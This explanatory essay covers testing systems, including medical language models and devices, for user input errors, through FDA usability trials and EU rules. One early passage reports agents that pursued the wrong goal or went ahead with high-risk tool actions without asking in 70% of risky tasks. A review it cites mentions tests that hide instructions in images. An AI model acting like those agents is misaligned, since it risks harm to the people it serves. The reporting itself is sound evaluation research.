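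The choice of questions also affects the score. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a test that first asks medical exam questions unaltered and keeps only those that the model answers correctly. This is a reasonable way to find fragile knowledge, but it means the score can only fall when the questions are altered. Some of the fall may be chance, because a model that guessed right the first time may guess wrong the next, even if the question is unchanged. If the alteration is an impossible value, the marking scheme also has to reward an objection instead of the original answer.

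A silent-failure rate can combine failures that need different fixes. When *Ambig-DS* left out how a task would be judged, 16% to 62% of runs failed silently. Some agents pursued the wrong goal, while others submitted a valid but nearly worthless result. Letting the agents ask questions reduced the first kind of failure to 4% or less, but the second kind persisted in weaker models.

Bao and colleagues measure silent failures that could do damage. Their safe action rate is the share of risky tasks in which an agent avoids a high-risk tool until it has asked a useful question or refused. Agents went ahead with high-risk actions in 70% of cases. An agent that never did anything would score perfectly, so the measure only makes sense alongside the share of tasks completed.

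The average size of an error depends heavily on a few large ones. If nine wrong doses are out by 1 unit and another is out by 100, the average is 10.9 units, which isn't close to any of them. The median is 1 unit, which hides the error that could kill the patient. Reporting the share of errors that are out by 2 or more and the share out by 10 or more avoids both problems.

### 239 warnings, 40 of them real

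False alarms can outnumber real warnings even when a check seems accurate. Suppose users make 10,000 entries, of which 50 are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 2% of the correct entries. It catches 40 errors, misses 10, and raises 199 false alarms on the 9,950 correct entries. Only 40 of the 239 warnings, about one in six, are real.

If *p* is the share of entries that are wrong, *c* the share of errors caught and *a* the share of correct entries flagged, then the share of warnings that are real is

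*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

This share depends strongly on *p*, which the tester chooses when injecting errors. Here is the same check at three error rates:

| Entries that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29%, the pooled rate for typing from forms | 23 | 199 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 10%, as in some tests with damaged tables | 800 | 180 | 82% |

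In real use, nine in ten of the check's warnings could be false, but a developer who tested it on a table with 10% of cells damaged would conclude that most warnings were worth reading.

Catching more errors would not raise the share of real warnings much. Even if the check caught all 50 errors in the original example, only one warning in five would be real. To make half of the warnings real while still catching 40 errors, the check could flag at most 40 of the correct entries, or about 0.4%.

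### How the mix of errors changes the score

The share of errors caught depends on which errors the tester includes. Suppose a system catches 95% of malformed values but only 20% of plausible wrong ones. If the test weights the two kinds equally, the system scores

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%

If nine errors in ten are plausible wrong values, it scores

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20% = 27.5%

Both calculations are correct, and the system is the same in each. Equal weights are convenient because they require no knowledge of users, but the resulting score predicts performance only if users make both kinds of error equally often. Someone who wanted to make the system look better could use a test in which 90% of the errors are malformed inputs and report 87.5%. Testers should therefore publish the result for each kind of error, so that readers can weight the results by how often each kind occurs in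 their own hospital or bank.

Many tests of medical language models use inputs that would hardly ever occur in a hospital. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies from January 2023 to September 2025 that tested such models with altered or misleading inputs. Two doctors judged whether a clinician could plausibly give a model these inputs in routine work. Eleven studies (33%) clearly met this standard, three mixed plausible and implausible tests, and 19 did not meet it.

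Fifteen of these 19 relied on deception, such as hiding instructions in an image or asking the model to explain why a wrong answer was right. Three used inputs that no clinic would produce, such as records with key medical terms replaced by an artificial marker. One changed a basic fact about the patient, such as their sex.

Honest errors did not count against a study. The reviewers accepted false information if the user was seeking clarification and the error could have come from a patient's faulty memory or a mistake at a shift handover. They also accepted missing information if the record described it as a clinician would, for example as "not available".

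The classification involves a lot of judgement. Chang and colleagues put Safrai's 2024 study, which tested whether small talk distracts ChatGPT, in the deception group, although doctors and patients do make small talk. They also rated one of their own studies as plausible. Other reviewers might get a figure somewhat above or below a third, but reclassifying a few studies would not result in most being rated realistic.

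Involving medical experts helped only partly. Eight of the 19 studies with experts were plausible, compared with three of the 14 without. Nearly all the studies also tested isolated prompts, but a doctor keeps adding information during a diagnosis and may notice an earlier mistake.

Chang and colleagues do not dismiss deceptive tests, which help find the worst a model can do. But such tests reveal little about how often a model will mishandle a doctor's ordinary mistakes.

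### Expected harm

A rare error can matter more than a common one if its consequences are much worse. A tester can combine frequency and consequences in one formula:

Expected harm = Σ *f*ₖ × *u*ₖ × *s*ₖ

The sum runs over the kinds of error, *k*. For each kind, *f* is how often it occurs, *u* is the chance that it goes unnoticed, and *s* is the average harm when it goes unnoticed. An error goes unnoticed only if both the system and the user miss it. If the system misses 80% of one kind and users notice a quarter of those, *u* is 60%.

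Take the system that catches 95% of malformed values and 20% of plausible wrong ones, and assume that users notice nothing. Of 50 errors, 5 are malformed and 45 are plausible. Suppose that a missed malformed value usually leads to a tenfold overdose and does 100 times as much harm as a missed plausible one:

| Kind of error | Number | Missed on average | Harm per missed error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
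| Malformed | 5 | 0.25 | 100 | 25 |
| Plausible wrong value | 45 | 36 | 1 | 36 |

The total harm is 61. Suppose the developers can make only one improvement. Catching 50% of plausible wrong values instead of 20% would raise the share of errors caught from 27.5% to 54.5% and reduce the harm to 47.5. Catching 99% of malformed values instead of 95% would be better because it would reduce the harm to 41, even though it would raise the share caught only to 27.9%.

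The formula leaves out the harm from false alarms, which take up time and can delay treatment. They can also raise *u* by leading users to dismiss warnings. A check that performs well in a test without users may therefore help less on a ward.

Researchers seldom measure all three terms for the same system. For *f*, there are overall error rates for typing from forms, but few figures for each kind of error on a particular device.

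Measuring the user's share of *u* requires experiments with people, but tests often neglect even the system's share. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical models and found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence of how a model handles typing errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) examined 53 medical benchmarks for language models and found that they systematically neglected robustness and whether models recognise their own uncertainty.

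Severity is probably the term researchers measure least. Most use a substitute, such as whether a number is off by a factor of ten.

Developers can still use the formula without exact values by working out how large an unknown term would have to be to change their decision. In the example, the better check for malformed values prevents 0.2 missed errors, and the better check for plausible ones prevents 13.5. The first is the better choice if a missed malformed value does more than 67.5 times as much harm as a missed plausible one. A doctor or pharmacist may be able to judge that, even if nobody can put a number on the harm.

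## Trials with people, and the rules that require them

Testers can find out how a system handles a wrong entry without involving users. Only trials with people can show whether users make that error, whether they notice it, and what they do when a warning appears. Medical device makers have the most developed method for these trials because regulators expect them to use it.

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the method from the first list of tasks to the final trial. The agency revised this guidance on 3 August 2026 without changing the method. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, lists three changes: new definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of a sample report outline.

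Outside the United States, manufacturers mostly follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard that regulators widely accept, according to Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023). The standard describes much the same process as the FDA does, but in different terms. For example, it calls the final trial a "summative evaluation", while the FDA calls it "human factors validation testing".

### Listing tasks and errors

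A hypothetical device calculates a drug dose from an adult's weight in kilograms. The manufacturer first describes who will use it and where. A nurse on a dark ward may misread the display, and someone in a room with several similar devices may pick up the wrong one.

The next stage is a task analysis, which breaks the use of the device into small steps. The FDA's example is a blood glucose meter, which takes seven steps to use: the user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. The meter does not register the last three steps, so a designer who thought only about buttons would overlook them.

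For each step, the manufacturer asks which errors users might make, what might cause them and what harm could follow. It can find some of the answers in recalls, the FDA's database of incident reports and complaints about older models. Anyone designing an insulin app today, for example, would find that the Omnipod 5 ignored a decimal point.

The manufacturer records the answers in a use-related risk analysis. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) shows the recommended columns. For the invented device, one error might look like this:

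| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Enter the patient's weight |
| Possible use error | Types the weight in pounds |
| Hazardous situation | The device calculates a dose for someone 2.2 times as heavy |
| Potential harm | Overdose |
| Severity | Serious |
| Critical task? | Yes |
| Risk control | "kg" in large type next to the number |
| How to test the control | Participants enter a weight in the final trial |

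A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or leaves it out. The FDA identifies these tasks by the severity of the harm, *s* in the expected-harm formula, and sets aside *f*, the frequency of the error. It does so because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and because nobody anticipates many of these errors until they watch people use the device. Tasks where errors are rare but deadly therefore still count as critical, but the process never produces an estimate of how many patients will be harmed.

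### Predicting errors with SHERPA

When a team brainstorms entries for the "possible use error" column, people who know the device well tend to think of errors they have already seen. SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, gives them a checklist. The psychologist David Embrey published it in 1986, originally for industries such as nuclear power.

The analyst starts from the task list and assigns each step to one of five types: action, retrieving information, checking, selection or communication. Each type has its own short list of possible errors. For example, an action can be incomplete, mistimed or done to the wrong object, and a check can be left out or made against the wrong thing. For each step, the analyst keeps the errors that seem credible and notes the consequence of each, whether a later step lets the user recover, how likely the error is (low, medium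 or high), whether it is critical, and a possible remedy.

Here is part of such an analysis for the invented device. The patient weighs 72 kg, or 159 pounds, and the dose is proportional to the weight:

| Step | Type | Credible error | Consequence | Chance to recover | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the weight on the chart | Retrieval | Wrong information: reads 159, the figure in pounds | Dose 2.2 times too large | Step 3, if the unit is visible | Display the unit prominently |
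| 2. Type the weight | Action | Incomplete: types 7 | About a tenth of the dose | Step 3 | Refuse weights impossible for an adult |
| 2. Type the weight | Action | Wrong key: types 78 | Dose 8% too large | Step 3 | Compare with the last recorded weight |
| 3. Compare the display with the chart | Checking | Check left out | Any earlier error remains | None | Read the weight directly from a scale |

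The "Chance to recover" column is the most useful part of this table. Step 3 is meant to catch three of the errors, but the eye-tracking experiment by Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues found that people often skip such checks. An analyst who knew this would hardly count step 3 as protection.

SHERPA describes errors by how they visibly depart from the task, as Hollnagel did, so the analyst does not need to know the cause. Its weakness is that the analyst examines each step separately, which leaves no place for an interruption between steps 1 and 2 that might make the nurse forget the number or return to the wrong patient.

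THEA, a method from the University of York, starts from a whole scenario instead. The analyst writes down who is involved, what is going on around them, which devices they use and how events might turn out differently. In one scenario from Fields, Harrison and Wright's *THEA*, air traffic control gives an airliner a new altitude. The pilots have to set it on a device that alerts them when they reach it, and also change the flight path in the aircraft's computer. An analyst who can see the whole scenario is more likely to ask what happens if a radio call interrupts the crew after the first entry. Writing scenarios takes longer than working through a checklist, though, and Fields and colleagues leave experts to judge when there are enough.

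Unlike methods such as THERP and CREAM, THEA deliberately does not estimate how likely an error is. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes THERP and CREAM as ways to quantify human error in specific tasks, and names scarce data as a persistent problem in the field. Data on typing errors on medical devices are also scarce.

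All these methods depend on what the analyst can imagine. The FDA considers trials with people necessary because use errors often surprise analysts.

### Early trials and redesign

The first trials take place while the design is still easy to change. In a cognitive walk-through, someone guides participants through a mock-up and asks them to think aloud. In simulated-use testing, participants work more independently with a prototype, perhaps on a dummy instead of a patient. The manufacturer can also have the software record actions that are too quick to observe. This is useful for data entry because a keystroke log shows the slips that participants corrected before anyone saw them.

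Company employees may take part at this stage. The FDA warns that their performance can be misleading because they know the device and may hesitate to criticise it.

When a trial reveals a dangerous error, the manufacturer can address it in three ways, which the FDA ranks by how well they work. The best is to change the design so that the error cannot happen, for example by having a scale send the weight to the device. The next best is to add protection within the device, such as a warning about an empty field. Instructions and training come last, because the manual may not be at hand and people forget what they learned.

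A remedy can create new errors. If the scale still shows the previous patient's weight, the device will receive a plausible but wrong value, and a nurse who no longer enters weights may be less likely to notice. The FDA therefore expects manufacturers to test whether each remedy works and whether it creates new hazards.

### The final trial

The final trial tests the finished design, including its labels, manual and training. At least 15 people from each distinct group of users take part, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 15 of each. For a device sold in the United States, participants should live there, partly because other countries use different units. A trial in Germany would probably not reveal that American nurses enter weights in pounds.

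Participants perform every critical task under realistic conditions, with distractions and poor light if real users would face them. The manufacturer defines in advance what counts as success. Participants may no longer think aloud, because people don't do that at work. They may consult the manual, but nobody tells them to. If real users would be trained, participants get the same training and then wait at least an hour, sometimes days, so that they have time to forget some of it.

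Observers record use errors and "close calls", in which the participant makes an error but corrects it before it could do harm. Afterwards, an interviewer asks about each one in neutral words, such as "What happened?" Participants may not have noticed the error, and their explanation may differ from what the observer assumed.

The manufacturer then traces each potentially serious error to its cause. The FDA gives hypothetical examples, and several concern data entry:

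| What the observer saw | What the user said | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interrupted user left some fields empty | Did not know that they were empty | The device gave no sign | Alert the user to missing data |
| Users entered weights in pounds | Did not realise that the device used only kilograms | The unit was hard to see | Make the unit more noticeable |
| A user did not notice that the device had dropped new settings | Thought that the device had kept them | The device reverted to the old settings without saying so | Alert the user when this happens |

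The first error is a lapse and the second is a mistake, but the remedy for both is to change the device, because blaming the nurse for inattention would leave the screen unchanged for the next nurse.

In another of the FDA's examples, three participants started to flush a tube while it was still attached to the patient. Observers could not tell why. In the interviews, the three said the options on the screen had confused them, and two others who had done the task correctly complained about the same thing. After a redesign, nobody in the repeat trial made the error. The two complaints are as useful here as the three errors, since counting failures alone would not have revealed them.

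Some errors do not lead to a redesign. In another example, several participants skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They had read the warning, but they did not use a wipe at home. Probably no change to the meter would have persuaded them, so the FDA would accept the remaining risk. Errors can also come from the trial itself, as when a participant does not check an expiry date because they assume that test supplies are fresh. The FDA accepts such explanations, but if a report contains many of them, the trial was probably unrealistic.

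These trials have no pass mark. If 14 of 15 participants enter the weight correctly and one enters it in pounds, the result is treated as a serious error, not a 93% success rate, and the manufacturer has to explain the error and, where possible, change the design to prevent it. Promising to fix the flaw in the next version is not acceptable, and neither is promising more training without evidence that it works.

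### What fifteen users can find

Suppose that each user makes a certain error with probability *p*. The probability that at least one of *n* users makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For an error that one user in ten makes, a trial with 15 users gives 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. The chance falls quickly for rarer errors:

| Probability per user | Chance of seeing the error with 15 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
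|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% | 9 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.29% | 4% | 1,032 |

The last row uses the pooled error rate for a single field typed from a paper form. If 15 nurses each enter one weight in a trial, almost certainly none of them will mistype it, even if the device later harms many patients.

A trial in which no user makes a particular error can show only that the error is not common. By the same calculation, if none of 15 users makes it, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, because at that rate one trial in twenty would miss the error.

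Repeating a task helps a trial catch slips. If each of the 15 users enters 20 weights, the trial has 300 entries, and at an error rate of 0.29%, the chance of at least one error rises to 58%. The real chance is probably somewhat lower, because a few careless typists tend to make most of the errors. The FDA allows repeated use in a trial if people would use the device often in practice. Repetition does little to reveal mistakes, since someone who believes the field is in pounds will enter all 20 weights in pounds.

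The FDA bases its minimum of 15 on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with different levels of experience used one piece of software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each size from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each sample had found:

| Users in the sample | Average share of problems found | Worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
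| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

These figures look much better than the 14% in the earlier table, but they leave out problems that none of the 60 people ran into. An error that affects 1% of users has only a 45% chance of appearing among 60 people, so more than half of such errors would be missing from the list. The experiment does show that samples of five are unreliable, since the worst one missed nearly half of the known problems.

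The FDA also objects that formulas like the one above assume the same fixed probability of error for every user. Differences between users do not matter much if the manufacturer picks participants at random. If one user in ten always makes an error and the others never do, the chance that 15 random users include such a person is still 79%. But manufacturers recruit volunteers, who may not include the people who struggle most. Diabetes can damage the eyes and the nerves in the fingers, and an insulin pump trial with 15 people who see well could miss an error that many patients would make every week. The FDA therefore recommends including people with the limitations the disease causes.

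Trials with people and error injection find different problems. A simulation can test a million mistyped weights overnight, including slips too rare to show up in any trial, but it contains only the errors that somebody programmed. The key presses simulated by Thimbleby and colleagues would never have produced a weight in pounds, because the simulation always started from the correct number. A trial can reveal that problem if just one nurse misreads the screen.

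### The Oxford trial

The same difference appears when people ask a language model for advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to say what the problem might be and what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

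The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), a press release about the trial, reports these averages:

| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarises a trial in which people given a model chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the condition.

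The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. In one example from the 2025 preprint, the scenario described gallstones. The participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour and followed a takeaway meal, but did not mention where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted this.

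On a form, these would be called missing values. A form could have required the user to enter the location of the pain, and a doctor would have asked about it. A conversation with a chatbot has no required fields, so users have to know which details matter. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that they often did not.

Missing information was only one cause of the poor results. The university also reports that slight differences in wording led to very different answers, and that the models mixed good advice with bad. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some participants misunderstood or ignored the advice. The trial was not designed to separate these causes, so it does not show how much better people would have done if they had told the model everything.

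Two other features of the trial limit how far its results apply to patients today. Participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to. All three models are also several generations old. Newer ones may ask more questions, which would help when users leave out details. Higher scores on medical exams would not be evidence that they do, because the models in the trial already identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when they had all the facts.

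Medical training does not guarantee a better result. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model did well by itself. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarises the trial.

A more recent study involved patients describing their own symptoms. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons they had defined beforehand, though they corrected or added to up to six. This is encouraging, but zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital. There was no comparison group,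 so the study cannot show whether the patients left out less than they would have with a doctor or a paper form.

### Simulated patients and real ones

Trials with over a thousand people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to simulate the user. The FDA's simulated-use testing, by contrast, puts real people in an artificial situation.

Bean and colleagues also tested simulated patients. They gave a language model the same scenarios and instructions as the human participants and had it talk to the models under test. According to the preprint, the simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for people. The press release states more generally that simulated interactions failed to predict the problems that arose with human users.

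The three figures suggest where information gets lost. Performance fell from 94.9% to 60.7% because the facts had to pass through a conversation, even with a simulated patient that writes fluently and follows instructions. The further fall to less than 34.5% came from differences between how real people and the simulated patient behave. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in front of it and can easily copy out the details, so it poorly imitates someone who does not realise that the location of the pain matters.

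Simulated typists are similarly biased towards good behaviour, or at least towards behaviour that is easy to model. Typoist, for example, imitated careful typists in a laboratory much better than it imitated ordinary phone users.

Simulated users can still help developers compare two versions of a system cheaply, or find a fault that occurs even when the user does everything right. Developers could also make them more realistic by instructing them to leave out the details that real people left out, but this requires a trial with real people first. Developers should not treat simulated users' success rate as a forecast for the public.

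### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring, emergency triage and many medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems, which would include a mistyped weight.

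The article sets no required level of resilience. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures, and it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they choose beforehand, so a company could comply by testing misspelled words but not wrong units.

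These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems classed as high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment software, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards detailing them were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. On that timetable, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The EU's separate medical device rules already require manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, whether or not the device contains AI.

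The American rules on user trials are more concrete but not binding. The FDA's guidance describes what the agency recommends, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Separate guidance of May 2026, which the agency has applied since 1 August, explains when a manufacturer should submit the results of a user trial. The FDA sorts submissions into three categories:

| Category | Situation | What the manufacturer submits |
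|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change that does not affect the interface, users, uses, surroundings, training or labels | A short summary |
| 2 | No critical task is new or affected, or a new trial is unnecessary for other reasons | A detailed justification |
| 3 | Critical tasks are involved and a new trial is needed | A full report with the trial's results |

An implanted drug pump belongs in category 3 if its programming screen changes from monochrome to a colour touchscreen. If a critical task changes but the existing safeguards still work, the manufacturer can submit a justification with objective evidence instead of a new trial (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*).

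The FDA's example for category 1 is software that detects lesions in the gut. The manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the interface, so no new user data is necessary. This is sensible for software that receives images from a camera, but it would be less reassuring for a prediction model with typed inputs. Even with the same interface, a retrained model can respond quite differently to an empty or mistyped field, and the earlier trial would have tested only how users cope with the old model's mistakes.

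In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering them from design to monitoring after sale. It recommends that manufacturers describe a model's inputs and test its performance, but it does not specify which input errors to test or set a maximum failure rate.

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. The exemption covers certain software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. It does not cover an insulin calculator for patients. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version recommended that such software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. Regulators rarely mention faulty inputs this specifically, but the FDA did not describe a test of whether the software points them out.

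None of these rules specifies a test for input errors. The final trial in the human-factors guidance comes closest. If entering a weight is a critical task, 15 people have to enter one while somebody watches, but the trial covers a mistyped weight only if one of them happens to mistype it.
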